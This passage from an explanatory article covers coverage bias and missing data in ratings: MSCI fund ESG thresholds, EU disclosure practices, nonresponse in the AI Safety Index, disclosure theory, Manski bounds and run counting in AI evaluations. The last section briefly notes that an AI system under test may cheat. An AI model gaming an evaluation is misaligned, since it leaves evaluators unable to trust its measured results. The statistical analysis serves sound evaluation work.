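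The bond threshold was 65% until April 2023. Mahmood (2023), in *Enhancements to MSCI's Fund ESG Ratings*, explains that bond funds often hold securities that MSCI doesn't rate, such as mortgage-backed bonds. These made up about 30% of the US bond market, and broad bond funds typically had coverage of 60% to 70%, so they were liable to fall out of the standard set. MSCI expected the lower threshold to bring in about 8,200 funds.

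That is a practical reason for lowering the threshold, but it doesn't show that a score at 50% coverage is as reliable as one at 65%. The coverage gap is also systematic, because the same types of security lack data in fund after fund. Adding thousands of funds could change other funds' rankings, since a fund's global percentile is the share of all ranked funds that score the same or lower.

Funds held by another fund don't have to meet the 65% threshold, but MSCI multiplies their weight by their coverage. In one example, a held fund makes up 20% of the parent fund and has 50% coverage, so its weight falls to 10%, which rescaling raises to 13.8%. Without the reduction, the covered half of that fund would also have represented the uncovered half. MSCI treats another held fund as entirely uncovered, despite its 85% coverage, because its holdings data are more than a year old.

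A publisher can set its coverage threshold based on the error it will accept. Suppose the missing entities could plausibly score 2 points lower than the covered ones, and the publisher will accept an error of 0.5 points. If c is the share of entities covered, then (1 − c) × 2 must be no more than 0.5, so coverage must be at least 75%. The publisher should also report how many results it withheld. If 40 of 100 funds miss the threshold, an average over the other 60 describes only those 60, just as each fund's score describes only its covered holdings.

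### What European firms do with missing data

The EU's rules on adverse-impact disclosures require firms to include all their investments. If a company has supplied no data, the firm must explain how it tried to get the data. Its efforts can include doing further research, using outside data providers or making "reasonable assumptions". In 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities examined 91 firms' statements and found that practice varied by indicator.

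Firms generally entered 0 for missing data on greenhouse gases, fossil fuels, biodiversity, water pollution, waste, breaches of international standards and controversial weapons. For the gender pay gap, women on boards, energy use and countries' emissions, they typically averaged over the companies or countries with data. One firm also did this for companies' greenhouse gas intensity, where others entered zeros. Two firms holding the invented portfolio could therefore report intensities of 80 (entering zeros) and 200 (averaging over companies with data).

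The choice may have more to do with formulas than with a wish to look good. Total emissions are a sum, so a company without data adds nothing, while the gender pay gap is an average over companies. This doesn't explain the zeros for greenhouse gas intensity, which is also an average. The European Supervisory Authorities also saw many indicators reported as "0", which firms said was true to the best of their knowledge. A zero could mean that the firm checked every company and found nothing, or that it had no data.

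The effect of these choices depends on how much is missing. The European Supervisory Authorities also looked at a separate set of fund-level data, which gives coverage for each indicator. For Article 8 funds, with every fund counted equally, it was:

| Indicator | Average coverage | Median coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Total greenhouse gas emissions | 77% | 87% |
| Hazardous and radioactive waste | 57% | 56% |
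| Gender pay gap | 34% | 29% |
| Emissions to water | 13% | 3% |

The median is the coverage of the fund in the middle of the ranking. For greenhouse gases, it is above the average because a minority of funds with poor coverage pull the average down. For water pollution, a minority with better coverage pull the average up, and at least half the funds have data on no more than about 3% of their holdings. The median fund also reports water emissions of 0, but a typical fund lacks data on nearly all of its holdings, so the 0 is not a sign of clean water.

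### Why the fall in reported waste is not an improvement

Between July 2024 and January 2025, the average hazardous and radioactive waste reported by Article 8 funds fell 41%, from 764 to 451 tonnes per €1 million invested, while the median stayed at 1 tonne. This apparent improvement in the average coincided with a rise in average coverage from 48% to 57% and in the number of funds with a figure from 6,213 to 6,857.

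If a fund renormalises, its figure can fall just because cleaner companies start reporting. Suppose a fund had a figure of 764 at 48% coverage, and companies worth another 9% of the fund reported no hazardous waste. Its figure would fall to 764 × 48/57, or 643, although no company had cut its waste. If the fund had filled its gaps with zeros, the same new data would have left its figure unchanged, and any waste reported by the new companies would have raised it. Nobody can tell which way the extra coverage moved the average without knowing which method each fund used.

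New funds could also have lowered the average, but by at most 72 tonnes if all the original funds stayed and their average didn't change. Even if all 644 new funds had reported zero, the overall average would have fallen only from 764 to 692.

Extreme values probably explain much of the rest. Half the funds report about 1 tonne or less, so nearly all of the 451 comes from the other half, and a few very large figures could account for most of it. For example, if ten funds confused tonnes with kilograms and entered 200 tonnes as 200,000, they would raise the 2024 average by more than 300. The European Supervisory Authorities found that a few firms had used the wrong units in their own statements.

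The firm-level statements also suggest that extreme values affect the averages. Among the 65 asset managers in that sample, average waste fell by 295 tonnes to 76, while the highest figure from any one firm fell by about 12,200. Divided among the roughly 60 firms that gave a figure, that drop accounts for about 200 of the 295 tonnes. In the fund data, the average carbon footprint also fell, by 211 tonnes, even though coverage fell by a point and the median fell by only 6 tonnes. Higher coverage is therefore not the only possible explanation for the fall in waste, and may not be the main one.

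To show a real improvement, a fund would have to compare the same companies in both periods, at the same weights. National supervisors reported several good practices to the European Supervisory Authorities, including breaking down each year's change into real changes at the companies, market movements, purchases and sales, and changes of scope or method. The definitions may also change soon. According to Eurosif (2026), a sustainable finance association, a European Parliament committee has proposed stronger indicators for investment products, but negotiations on the final law were still to come in September 2026.

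### When imputation is defensible

Imputation can be better than renormalising when the publisher knows something useful about the missing companies. Suppose the missing 60% of the invented portfolio is split equally between electricity producers and retailers, and other companies in those sectors average 600 and 100 respectively. The mean of those two averages is the 350. Renormalising would ignore the electricity producers and treat all the missing companies as having an intensity of 200.

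The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the known characteristics predict the missing value. A publisher can test this by hiding some of the figures it has, predicting them from sector and size, and measuring the errors. But the test uses only companies that disclosed. If the electricity producers that did not disclose average 800, rather than the 600 of those that did, the portfolio's true figure is 350 instead of the estimated 290, and the test would not reveal the error.

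Imputation also works better for a portfolio than for a single company, because errors in both directions partly cancel out. MSCI's "Indicative ESG Scores" estimate a company's score from those of rated companies similar in sector, location and size (MSCI, 2026). They take no account of anything else about the company. An investor could use them to fill gaps in a portfolio average, but they are little help in choosing between two retailers of the same size in the same country.

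More detailed models may separate such companies better. Clarity AI, another ratings provider, uses machine learning to estimate missing data from more than 300 features of each company. Users still need to know how large the errors are on companies the model was not trained on.

Some missing facts are poorly suited to estimation by any model because they depend on what a particular organisation did. Examples are whether a company has broken labour standards and whether an AI developer has tested its latest system for dangerous capabilities. An estimated probability could contribute to an industry-wide total, but entering "yes" for a specific company because its competitors said yes would be inventing a result.

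Readers must be able to tell an imputed value from a measured one. MSCI gives the estimated company scores a different name from its ESG ratings. For its indexes, MSCI (2026) reports exposure to companies with reported emissions separately from exposure to companies with estimated emissions. The European Supervisory Authorities recommend a similar separation for investment firms.

In the invented portfolio, the publisher could report "290, with 60% of the portfolio estimated from sector averages" and give the 200 for the covered companies next to it. The publisher should still report coverage by company data as 40%. A field that counts estimates as data, like the one in the European ESG Template, would show 100%. Printing the result as 290.4 would suggest more precision than it has, because an error of 50 tonnes in the estimate of 350 moves the result by 30.

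The publisher should keep each estimate after an entity reports its real figure, so that it can separate corrections from real changes in emissions and check whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low. Suppose an electricity producer that makes up 10% of the portfolio, with an imputed intensity of 600, publishes a figure of 400. The portfolio's result falls by 20 tonnes only because the estimate was too high.

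## Why entities without results tend to differ

A percentage for the covered entities alone has the same kind of error as a renormalised average. Subtracting p, the pass rate for the universe, from p_covered, the pass rate for the covered subset, gives:

bias = p_covered − p = (1 − c) × (p_covered − p_uncovered)

The bias is zero only if the evaluator has covered everyone or the two groups have the same pass rate. If 3 of the 12 unexamined AI developers would pass, the bias is 0.6 × (75% − 25%), or 30 percentage points, which is the difference between the published 75% and the true 45%.

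The bias equals the share of entities without results multiplied by the average difference between entities with and without results, so coverage alone is a poor guide to accuracy. The bias is 5 points with 90% coverage and a 50-point difference, but 3 points with 40% coverage and a 5-point difference.

Higher coverage can make the bias worse. Suppose a ninth developer volunteers for examination because it expects to pass, and it does. Coverage rises from 40% to 45% and the published pass rate rises to 7/9, or 78%, but the true share is still 45%, so the bias grows from 30 points to 33.

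A true share of 45% would also mean that the evaluator had examined six of the nine developers that would pass but only two of the 11 that would fail. If it had chosen the eight at random, it would get at least six passes only about 4% of the time. *Self-selection*, in which entities determine whether they are covered by choosing whether to answer, disclose or submit, could easily produce such a result.

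### Who answered the AI Safety Index survey

The AI Safety Index offers a rough illustration of this bias, because five of its nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey but reviewers graded all nine. In the Summer 2026 edition, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, the overall scores were:

| Company | Answered the survey | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 |
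| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 |

The five companies that answered average 1.83, the other four average 0.58, and all nine average 1.27. If the institute had published an average for the respondents only, the bias would have been:

4/9 × (1.83 − 0.58) = 0.56

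On the institute's grading scale, that is the difference between a C− and a D.

The respondents also hold the five highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with a company's score, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. But the fifth and sixth scores differ by only 0.01, so a slightly different judgement by one reviewer could have put a non-respondent in the top five without noticeably changing the averages.

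Answering the survey can itself raise a company's score, so higher scores among companies that answered don't necessarily mean that safer companies are more willing to answer. The institute designed the survey to fill gaps in public information, and reviewers saw the answers alongside the public evidence. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind got some credit for policy details they gave in the survey or for related arrangements they had made public, such as an anonymous hotline. Reviewers could not have credited a company that had an equally good policy but neither published it nor answered the survey.

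Answering the survey is also one of the index's 37 indicators, but its direct effect on the overall score is probably small. It is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, which is one of six domains. Reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, but if they weighted the ten equally, answering could add at most about 0.07 (4.3/60) to the overall score, compared with a gap of 1.25 between the two groups.

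The extra evidence from the answers could matter more, and the grades for each domain help show how much. The "current harms" domain relies mainly on safety benchmarks and documented incidents, which outsiders can examine without a company's help. If survey answers explained most of the gap, the gap should be much smaller there. Converting the published letter grades to numbers gives these averages:

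| Domain | Five that answered | Four that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| Current harms | 1.82 | 0.60 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.88 | 0.43 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 |

The gap for current harms is about 1.2, almost the same as the overall gap, so the survey answers probably explain only a small part of it. But this is weak evidence, because there are only nine companies and a reviewer who graded several domains may have carried an impression from one to another. The pattern is also less consistent in this domain, where Alibaba, which didn't answer, got a C−, the same as Z.ai and better than Meta's D−.

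A third factor may influence both a company's score and its decision to answer. A company with a large safety team is likely to have better practices and someone who can fill in the questionnaire. Reviewers found that Mistral consistently plays down the risks of advanced AI, and a company with that attitude has less reason to invest in safety or to answer questions about it.

xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Its silence may have contributed, but reviewers also criticised gaps in its testing and reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual abuse material involving children. Z.ai's grade fell too, from D to D−, although it did answer.

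Five of eight companies answered for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). The response rate has fallen from 63% to 56%, but only because the institute added Mistral, which didn't answer. Among the original eight, the number of respondents is still five, but since xAI stopped answering, another of the eight must have started. A publisher that reports only the response rate would miss this change.

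### How reviewers graded missing evidence

The four low scores may partly reflect what the companies didn't disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It therefore leaves out some important practices. For example, it doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) from theft, because they rarely publish this.

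For other practices, reviewers had to decide what an absence of evidence meant, and they disagreed. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. All three got an F. Alibaba got a D−, even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation there. The domain also covers company structure, so the grades don't prove that reviewers punished silence more than misconduct. But readers can't tell from an F alone whether reviewers found bad conduct or very little evidence.

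On risk assessment, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F because they offered little or nothing to assess. That is a fair grade for disclosure, but it is a fair grade for testing only if the companies that published nothing also did little or no testing.

An evaluator could publish a grade for the practices it found and a separate measure of how much evidence it had. If it had almost no evidence about a company, it could withhold the grade.

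The 0.56 is therefore the bias relative to the scores that reviewers gave, not to how safe the companies are. If the four silent companies do more than they disclose, the true difference between the groups is smaller.

### Why silence should be a bad sign

Economists have an argument for treating a company's silence as bad news. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that nearly every company will disclose voluntarily if readers are sceptical enough.

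Suppose five AI developers have each run the same safety test and got 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 points. Each can publish its score or keep quiet, and each wants customers to think its score is high. Customers can't see the missing scores, so they assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones. The developers then reason as follows:

| Scores still secret | What customers assume | Who gains by publishing |
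|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Each time the better developers publish, the average of the rest falls, which gives the best remaining developer a reason to publish too. In the end only the worst developer is silent, and customers correctly assume it scored 10. If AI companies and customers behaved like this, voluntary disclosure would leave almost no gaps, and a blank would be as informative as a published result.

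The argument needs several assumptions:

- Publishing costs nothing.
- Companies can withhold a result but can't publish a false one.
- Customers know that every company has a result.
- Customers and companies agree on which results are good.
- Customers draw the right conclusion from silence.

The cost of publishing can by itself stop the process early. Suppose publishing is only worthwhile if it raises customers' estimate of a developer by more than 25 points. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish, but the one with 50 would gain only 20 points over the 30 that customers assume, so it stays silent. A customer who assumes the worst would then put that developer at 10, which is 40 points too low.

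The process also stops early if some developers never ran the test. If there are also five untested developers that would average 50 if tested, the developers with 90, 70 and 50 still publish. The silent group then consists of the developers with 30 and 10 and the five untested ones, with an average of about 41. The developer with 30 has no reason to publish, because it looks better grouped with the untested developers.

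In AI evaluations, a missing result can mean that the test was never run. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies has run human uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed. These controlled experiments measure how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm. So when a trial result is missing for one of these models, the company is not hiding a bad result, although its decision not to run the trial may still deserve criticism. Companies may also be able to publish false results, because the institute can't independently verify what they report and has to assume that it is true.

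### Whether people are sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. If the argument held, nearly all senders would have disclosed.

Instead, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The players' reported beliefs help explain why. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Receivers also acted largely in line with their own beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about withheld information, so it made sense for senders to withhold unfavourable information.

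The effect on the five developers would be large. Suppose customers assume that every silent developer scores 50, and never revise this. The developers with 90 and 70 publish, and the others have nothing to gain. The three silent developers really average 30, so customers overestimate them by 20 points. A publisher that averaged only the published scores would do even worse. It would report 80, although the true average for all five is 50:

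0.6 × (80 − 30) = 30

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People who use ratings seldom get it either, because they rarely learn what a missing result would have been. Professional investors may be more careful than players in a laboratory game, but a publisher shouldn't rely on that.

### Reasons for silence unrelated to poor performance

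Good companies may stay silent too, and the simplest reason is the work it takes to respond. The Future of Life Institute sent out its 35-question survey on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. A company with a large policy team can respond in six weeks, but a smaller one may prefer to have its engineers work on something else. A company whose staff work mainly in another language faces extra work and a greater risk that its answers will be misunderstood.

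Legal risk can also discourage answers, because anything a company writes about its safety practices might become evidence in court. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered even though OpenAI and Google face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots contributed to deaths.

Disclosure rules also differ by country. Chinese law requires AI developers to register algorithms and carry out security assessments before release, so a developer that tells the public little may have told its regulator more. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules and noted that they may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments. But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most serious risks from advanced AI, so the regulator may not have information about those risks either. Z.ai, a Chinese company, did answer, so neither law nor language makes answering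 impossible.

Some information is dangerous to publish. An attacker could use a detailed description of how a developer protects its model weights, or a list of the requests that got past its safeguards. But a developer can often publish a summary and show the details to an evaluator in confidence, so security is a better reason for withholding details than for withholding everything.

A company may also object to the evaluator. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Companies that reject this position might not want to help the institute grade them.

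An evaluator can investigate these explanations by asking silent companies why they didn't answer and offering them a shorter questionnaire. If it has budget left, it can also pick a few of them at random and concentrate on getting their results. In the example of the 20 developers, it could draw 4 of the 12 it hasn't examined. If all 4 took part and 1 passed, the estimate of p_uncovered would be 25%, which gives 45% for all 20. An estimate from four companies is very rough, but these four would be a random sample of the missing group, unlike the companies that seem most willing to take part.

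### Which companies ESG raters cover and score well

ESG raters have the same problem with many more companies. IOSCO found that they favour large, listed companies in developed markets. A German asset manager compared the three biggest raters' coverage of several share indices, including some for small and very small European companies. According to Portfolio Adviser's *ESG ratings ‘skewed towards large companies’*, the manager found generally good coverage of companies with high market values and a "steep drop" for those with lower ones.

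Large companies also tend to get better scores. Drempetic and colleagues identified this size bias in 2020 in an older database from the data provider Refinitiv. Refinitiv had claimed to have minimised the bias, but *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) found it was still there, using a statistical model that explained companies' scores by their size and other characteristics. *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, a summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, reports that the bias has grown since 2019. It lists employees, total assets, market value and revenue as the measures of size.

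If a rater is more likely to cover large companies, and large companies score better, the average for covered companies will be too high. Suppose a universe has 40 large companies that would average 60 points and 60 small ones that would average 40, and within each size group the covered companies are typical:

| | Companies | Covered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 36 | 60 |
| Small | 60 | 12 | 40 |
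| All | 100 | 48 | 48 |

The 48 covered companies average 55 because three quarters of them are large. The average for all companies, covered or not, is 48, so the bias is 7 points.

Here the rater can correct the bias by weighting each size group's average by the group's share of the universe, which gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48. With real data, it would first have to ask how the 12 small companies came to be covered. If they volunteered because they had good results, and the other 48 would average 30, the true average is 43.2 and the corrected figure is still nearly 5 points too high.

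Weighting also can't correct scores that are wrong. Large companies may score higher because they perform better, or because they have more staff to write sustainability reports and answer raters' questions. If a rater gives the worst mark for unreported data, the small companies' average of 40 partly measures how little they disclose. The same may be true of the silent AI companies' scores.

Comparing two raters is also only a partial check, because both may have data on the same kinds of companies. In *Evaluating the ESG Ratings of Global Firms*, Wu and Raghupathi tested whether Refinitiv's ratings differ by location, industry and company size, using 1,982 companies on four continents from 2015 to 2025. They found significant variation and used S&P Global's scores as a cross-check, but only 1,397 companies (70%) had scores from both raters. If the other 585 are mostly smaller companies,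 the cross-check is weakest for the group where missing data are most likely to matter.

Extending coverage to smaller companies reduces this problem but can create another if the rater scores companies relative to their peers. Suppose a large company does better than 40 of its 100 peers. The rater then adds 100 smaller companies, and the large company does better than 70 of them. It now does better than 110 of 200, so its percentile rises from 40 to 55 even though its conduct hasn't changed.

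## Limiting what the uncovered entities could change

An evaluator can calculate how far missing results could move the published figure, even though it usually can't calculate the bias from self-selection without those results. The method, which Charles Manski introduced in 1989, is to calculate the figure twice, filling in every missing result first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. Econometricians call the two answers *worst-case bounds*.

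If all 12 unexamined AI developers would fail, 6 of the 20 pass, or 30%. If all 12 would pass, 18 of the 20 do, or 90%. For any share, the formulas are:

lowest = c × p_covered

highest = c × p_covered + (1 − c)

The width of the range is 1 − c, the uncovered share, because switching every uncovered entity from fail to pass adds that share to the overall pass rate. The covered entities' results shift the range but don't change its width. If all 8 examined developers had passed, the range would be 40% to 100%, and if none had, it would be 0% to 60%.

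Some figures in earlier sections are the lower bounds of such ranges, including those that count silence as failure and MSCI's "at least 26.7%" for tobacco.

The bounds require a correct count of the universe and correct results for the covered subset, but no assumption about the missing results. If there were actually 30 developers, the range would be 20% to 93%. Imputed values have to count as missing because an estimate doesn't rule out any possible result.

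### Scores and other averages

For a score on a fixed scale, the lowest and highest possible scores take the place of fail and pass:

lowest = c × covered average + (1 − c) × bottom of the scale

highest = c × covered average + (1 − c) × top of the scale

Suppose a fund scores 8 out of 10 on 65% of its weight, which is just enough coverage for MSCI's standard set. The covered holdings contribute 0.65 × 8, or 5.2, and the other 35% can add anything from 0 to 3.5, so the whole fund's score lies between 5.2 and 8.7. Because 8 is a high score, full coverage could lower it by as much as 2.8 points but raise it by at most 0.7. On MSCI's scale, the published grade would be AA, and the possible grades would run from BBB to AAA.

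Bounds also help in comparing two funds. A second fund that scores 6 on 95% of its weight lies between 5.7 and 6.2. That range falls inside the first fund's, so the published scores alone don't prove that the first fund is better. But the first fund would score higher than the second fund's maximum of 6.2 if the first fund's uncovered holdings averaged more than about 2.9.

Carbon intensity has no maximum, so when some companies' data are missing, the average has no upper bound, but the median can still have one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* gives the general formula. For example, seven of nine companies report intensities of 50, 80, 100, 150, 200, 400 and 900 tonnes. The median of all nine is the fifth-lowest value, which is 100 if both missing companies are cleaner than the rest and 200 if both are dirtier, however dirty they are. The median has an upper bound whenever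 more than half the companies have data.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

A publisher that knows something about the missing entities can use it to get a narrower range:

| Assumption about the 12 unexamined developers | How many of them pass | Range for all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 12 | 30% to 90% |
| They pass no more often than the 8 examined | 0 to 9 | 30% to 75% |
| Their pass rate is 25 to 50 points lower | 3 to 6 | 45% to 60% |
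| They pass exactly as often | 9 | 75% |

Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." A headline of "75%" depends on the assumption in the last row of the table, which is the strongest.

The assumption in the second row is often reasonable when developers chose whether to take part, since those expecting to fail had a reason to stay away. It would be wrong if the evaluator had picked the 8 because it suspected them of poor practice. The other 12 would then probably pass at least as often as the 8, and the range would be 75% to 90%.

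The third row needs evidence about the size of the difference, perhaps from an earlier year in which the evaluator eventually examined everyone. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows that the width is then the uncovered share multiplied by the uncertainty about the difference, here 0.6 × 25, or 15 points.

Knowing why results are missing can also narrow the range, as in the HIV study in Malawi. Suppose the evaluator chose 12 of the 20 developers at random, and 8 took part while 4 refused. The other 8 were left out by chance, so they should resemble the 12 chosen. Between 6 and 10 of those 12 would pass, or 50% to 83%, depending on how the 4 that refused would have done. Apart from sampling error, the same range applies to all 20, and it is 33 points wide instead of 60.

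A reader with two reports on the same universe can combine their ranges without further assumptions. If a second evaluator applied the same standard to 10 of the 20 developers and 4 passed, its range is 20% to 70%. Both ranges must contain the true share, so it lies between 30% and 70%. If two such ranges don't overlap, the evaluators must have used different universes or standards, or one of them made a mistake.

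### How many of the missing would have to pass

It is often easier to start from the claim and ask what the missing entities would have to be like for it to be true. For "most AI developers pass", at least 11 of the 20 must pass. Six are known to, so at least 5 of the 12 unexamined developers (42%) would have to pass as well. In general:

required pass rate among the uncovered = (target − c × p_covered) / (1 − c)

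To reach a target of 50%, 4 of the 12 uncovered entities (33%) would have to meet the criterion. Together with the 6 covered entities that already meet it, that would make exactly 10 of 20, so a majority would require a fifth uncovered entity.

This is the *tipping point* for the claim. Readers can compare the 42% with the 75% among examined developers and judge whether the two groups could differ that much. 5 of 12 seems likely enough if the unexamined developers mostly ran out of time to respond, but much less certain if they refused after seeing the questions.

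At least a quarter of developers would pass even if all 12 unexamined developers failed. For at least 80% to pass, 10 of the 12 (83%) would have to pass, a higher rate than among the examined developers. The fund that scores 8 would keep its AA grade if its uncovered holdings averaged at least about 5.6.

### Why a confidence interval doesn't replace bounds

An evaluator might instead put a 95% confidence interval around its 6 passes out of 8. A standard method gives about 35% to 97%. This looks similar to the range of 30% to 90%, but it accounts for the chance variation in picking 8 developers at random from a very large population, not for developers choosing whether to take part. It also includes values above 90%, which are impossible here because 2 of the 20 developers have already failed.

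A larger sample narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't narrow the bounds if coverage stays the same. Suppose there are 2,000 developers, the evaluator examines 800, and 600 pass. The confidence interval shrinks to about 72% to 78%, but coverage is still 40%, so the bounds are still 30% to 90%. If the 800 volunteered and the true share among all 2,000 is 45%, the narrower confidence interval doesn't contain it.

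Dominitz and Manski analyze a New York Times/Siena College poll from summer 2024. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 responded, or about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski allow for any possible preferences among the people who didn't respond and get 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. The two margins aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a 95% margin and the second is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, but they are so far apart that this hardly matters.

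They also try a narrower assumption, that support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. The estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points, so this fairly modest assumption is enough to remove Trump's lead.

The 50.1% is roughly the midpoint of the worst-case range. For the 20 developers, the midpoint is 60%, which is at most 30 points from the true figure, while the 75% could be 45 points too high. The midpoint is a cautious choice if a single number is required, but it isn't evidence about the missing developers, since it would be 50% even with no coverage at all.

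### Following up a random few

The most reliable way to narrow the range is to get results for a random sample of the missing entities. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this in 1946 for mail surveys. The survey office sends interviewers to a random sample of the people who didn't reply. It then combines their answers with the mailed ones, counting each interviewed person as several who didn't reply.

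In the follow-up described earlier, 1 of 4 randomly drawn developers passed. Each of the 4 represents 3 developers, which gives the estimate of 45%. The follow-up also narrows the worst-case bounds to 35% and 75%, because the evaluator now has results for 12 developers, of which 7 pass. These bounds don't depend on the 4 having been chosen at random.

Because the 4 runs were chosen at random from the missing 12, a confidence interval makes sense for the missing group. With 1 pass among the 4, a 95% interval for the number of passes in the 12 is 1 to 8, which gives a pass rate of 35% to 70% for all 20. That range is still wide, but only because of sampling error, which examining more of the 12 would reduce. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* makes a similar case for business surveys, in which small firms in effect "opt in" by replying.

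Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up would answer. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, consider that unrealistic today. If 1 of the 4 developers refuses and 1 of the other 3 passes, the follow-up pass rate is between 25% and 50%, and the estimated pass rate for all 20 is between 45% and 60%.

It is therefore better to follow up a few entities thoroughly than many lightly. In simulations based on real business data, Neusy and colleagues compared ways to spend a fixed follow-up budget. The best choice was roughly the smallest sample that would use up the budget, with staff calling each firm until it answered or refused. A larger sample with fewer calls per firm left more cases unresolved. They also advise closing the first round before drawing the follow-up sample, because late replies complicate the estimate. Business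 surveys normally follow up every very large firm, since losing one can distort a total. An evaluator that weights developers by number of users should likewise follow up all the largest developers.

A short questionnaire helps too. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a postal survey with response rates of 27% in one state and 39% in another. The researchers drew 1,300 non-respondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90%. In the state with the 27% response rate, the worst-case range for a yes-or-no question would have been 73 points wide without the follow-up. If 90% of the follow-up sample there answered, the range narrows to about 7 points (0.73 × 0.10), plus sampling error.

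### Reweighting by known characteristics

If a follow-up is impossible, the evaluator can reweight by characteristics that it knows for the whole universe, as in the earlier example of large and small companies. Suppose 5 of the 20 developers are large and 15 are small. The evaluator examined all 5 large ones, which all passed, and 3 small ones, of which 1 passed. Reweighting changes the result from 75% to 50%:

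5/20 × 100% + 15/20 × 33% = 50%

Reweighting by size assumes that the 12 unexamined small developers would pass as often as the 3 examined ones. This requires that, apart from chance, pass rates differ between covered and uncovered developers only because of size. If they differ for other reasons, reweighting can make the error larger. For example, if 8 of the 12 would pass, the true share is 70%, which is closer to the unadjusted 75% than to the reweighted estimate.

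The evaluator can't check the assumption behind reweighting with the results it has, as *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* points out. If the evaluator knows nothing about the unexamined developers, the bounds stay at 30% and 90% after reweighting. Knowing a developer's size narrows them only if the evaluator also knows something about how unexamined developers of that size perform. Reweighting is still worth doing when a characteristic such as size clearly affects both coverage and results, but the publisher should name the characteristic and print the unadjusted figure too.

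### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the errors it produced were too large to be useful. Many researchers still prefer a single number. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, notes that government agencies commonly publish survey-based figures as single numbers, and that the standard practice is to treat non-response as random after adjusting for known characteristics.

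Manski replies that a wide range accurately reports how little the data establish. Without assumptions, the Trump–Biden poll is consistent with support for Trump anywhere from about 1% to 99%. That range is too wide to plan a campaign with, but the conventional estimate of 54.4% looks precise because it relies on an assumption about the 98.6% of people who didn't respond, and the poll contains no evidence for that assumption.

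The objection is stronger when applied to the extremes. Hardly anyone believes that all 12 unexamined developers would fail, or that all would pass, but the bounds don't reflect how unlikely either outcome is. An evaluator with good reason to think that between 2 and 9 of them would pass should say so and publish a range of 40% to 75%. It should also publish its reason and the full range of 30% to 90%, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own numbers.

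Wide bounds also show how much examining more developers would reduce the uncertainty. Each additional developer the evaluator examines narrows the range by 5 points, whether that developer passes or fails, so examining four more would narrow it from 60 points to 40.

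## Counting tasks and runs within one AI evaluation

The universe in a single AI evaluation is a set of test tasks. The evaluator often has the system try each task several times, and each try is a *run*. Tasks and runs can drop out of the count at every stage. A task may turn out to be faulty, a run may crash, and the system may cheat or decline to answer. Some tasks also lack a human result to compare with the system's. Evaluators who treat these cases differently can publish very different scores from the same logs.

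### Tasks, runs and actions

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, launches six runs per task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In an invented set of 12 such tasks, where the mixed ones succeed in half their runs, three percentages are possible:

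| What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful runs | 36 of 72 (50%) |
| Tasks solved at least once | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Tasks solved every time | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying needs the 67% figure, and someone who wants to leave the system unattended needs the 33% figure. The 67% would probably rise with more runs per task, so it means little without the number of runs.

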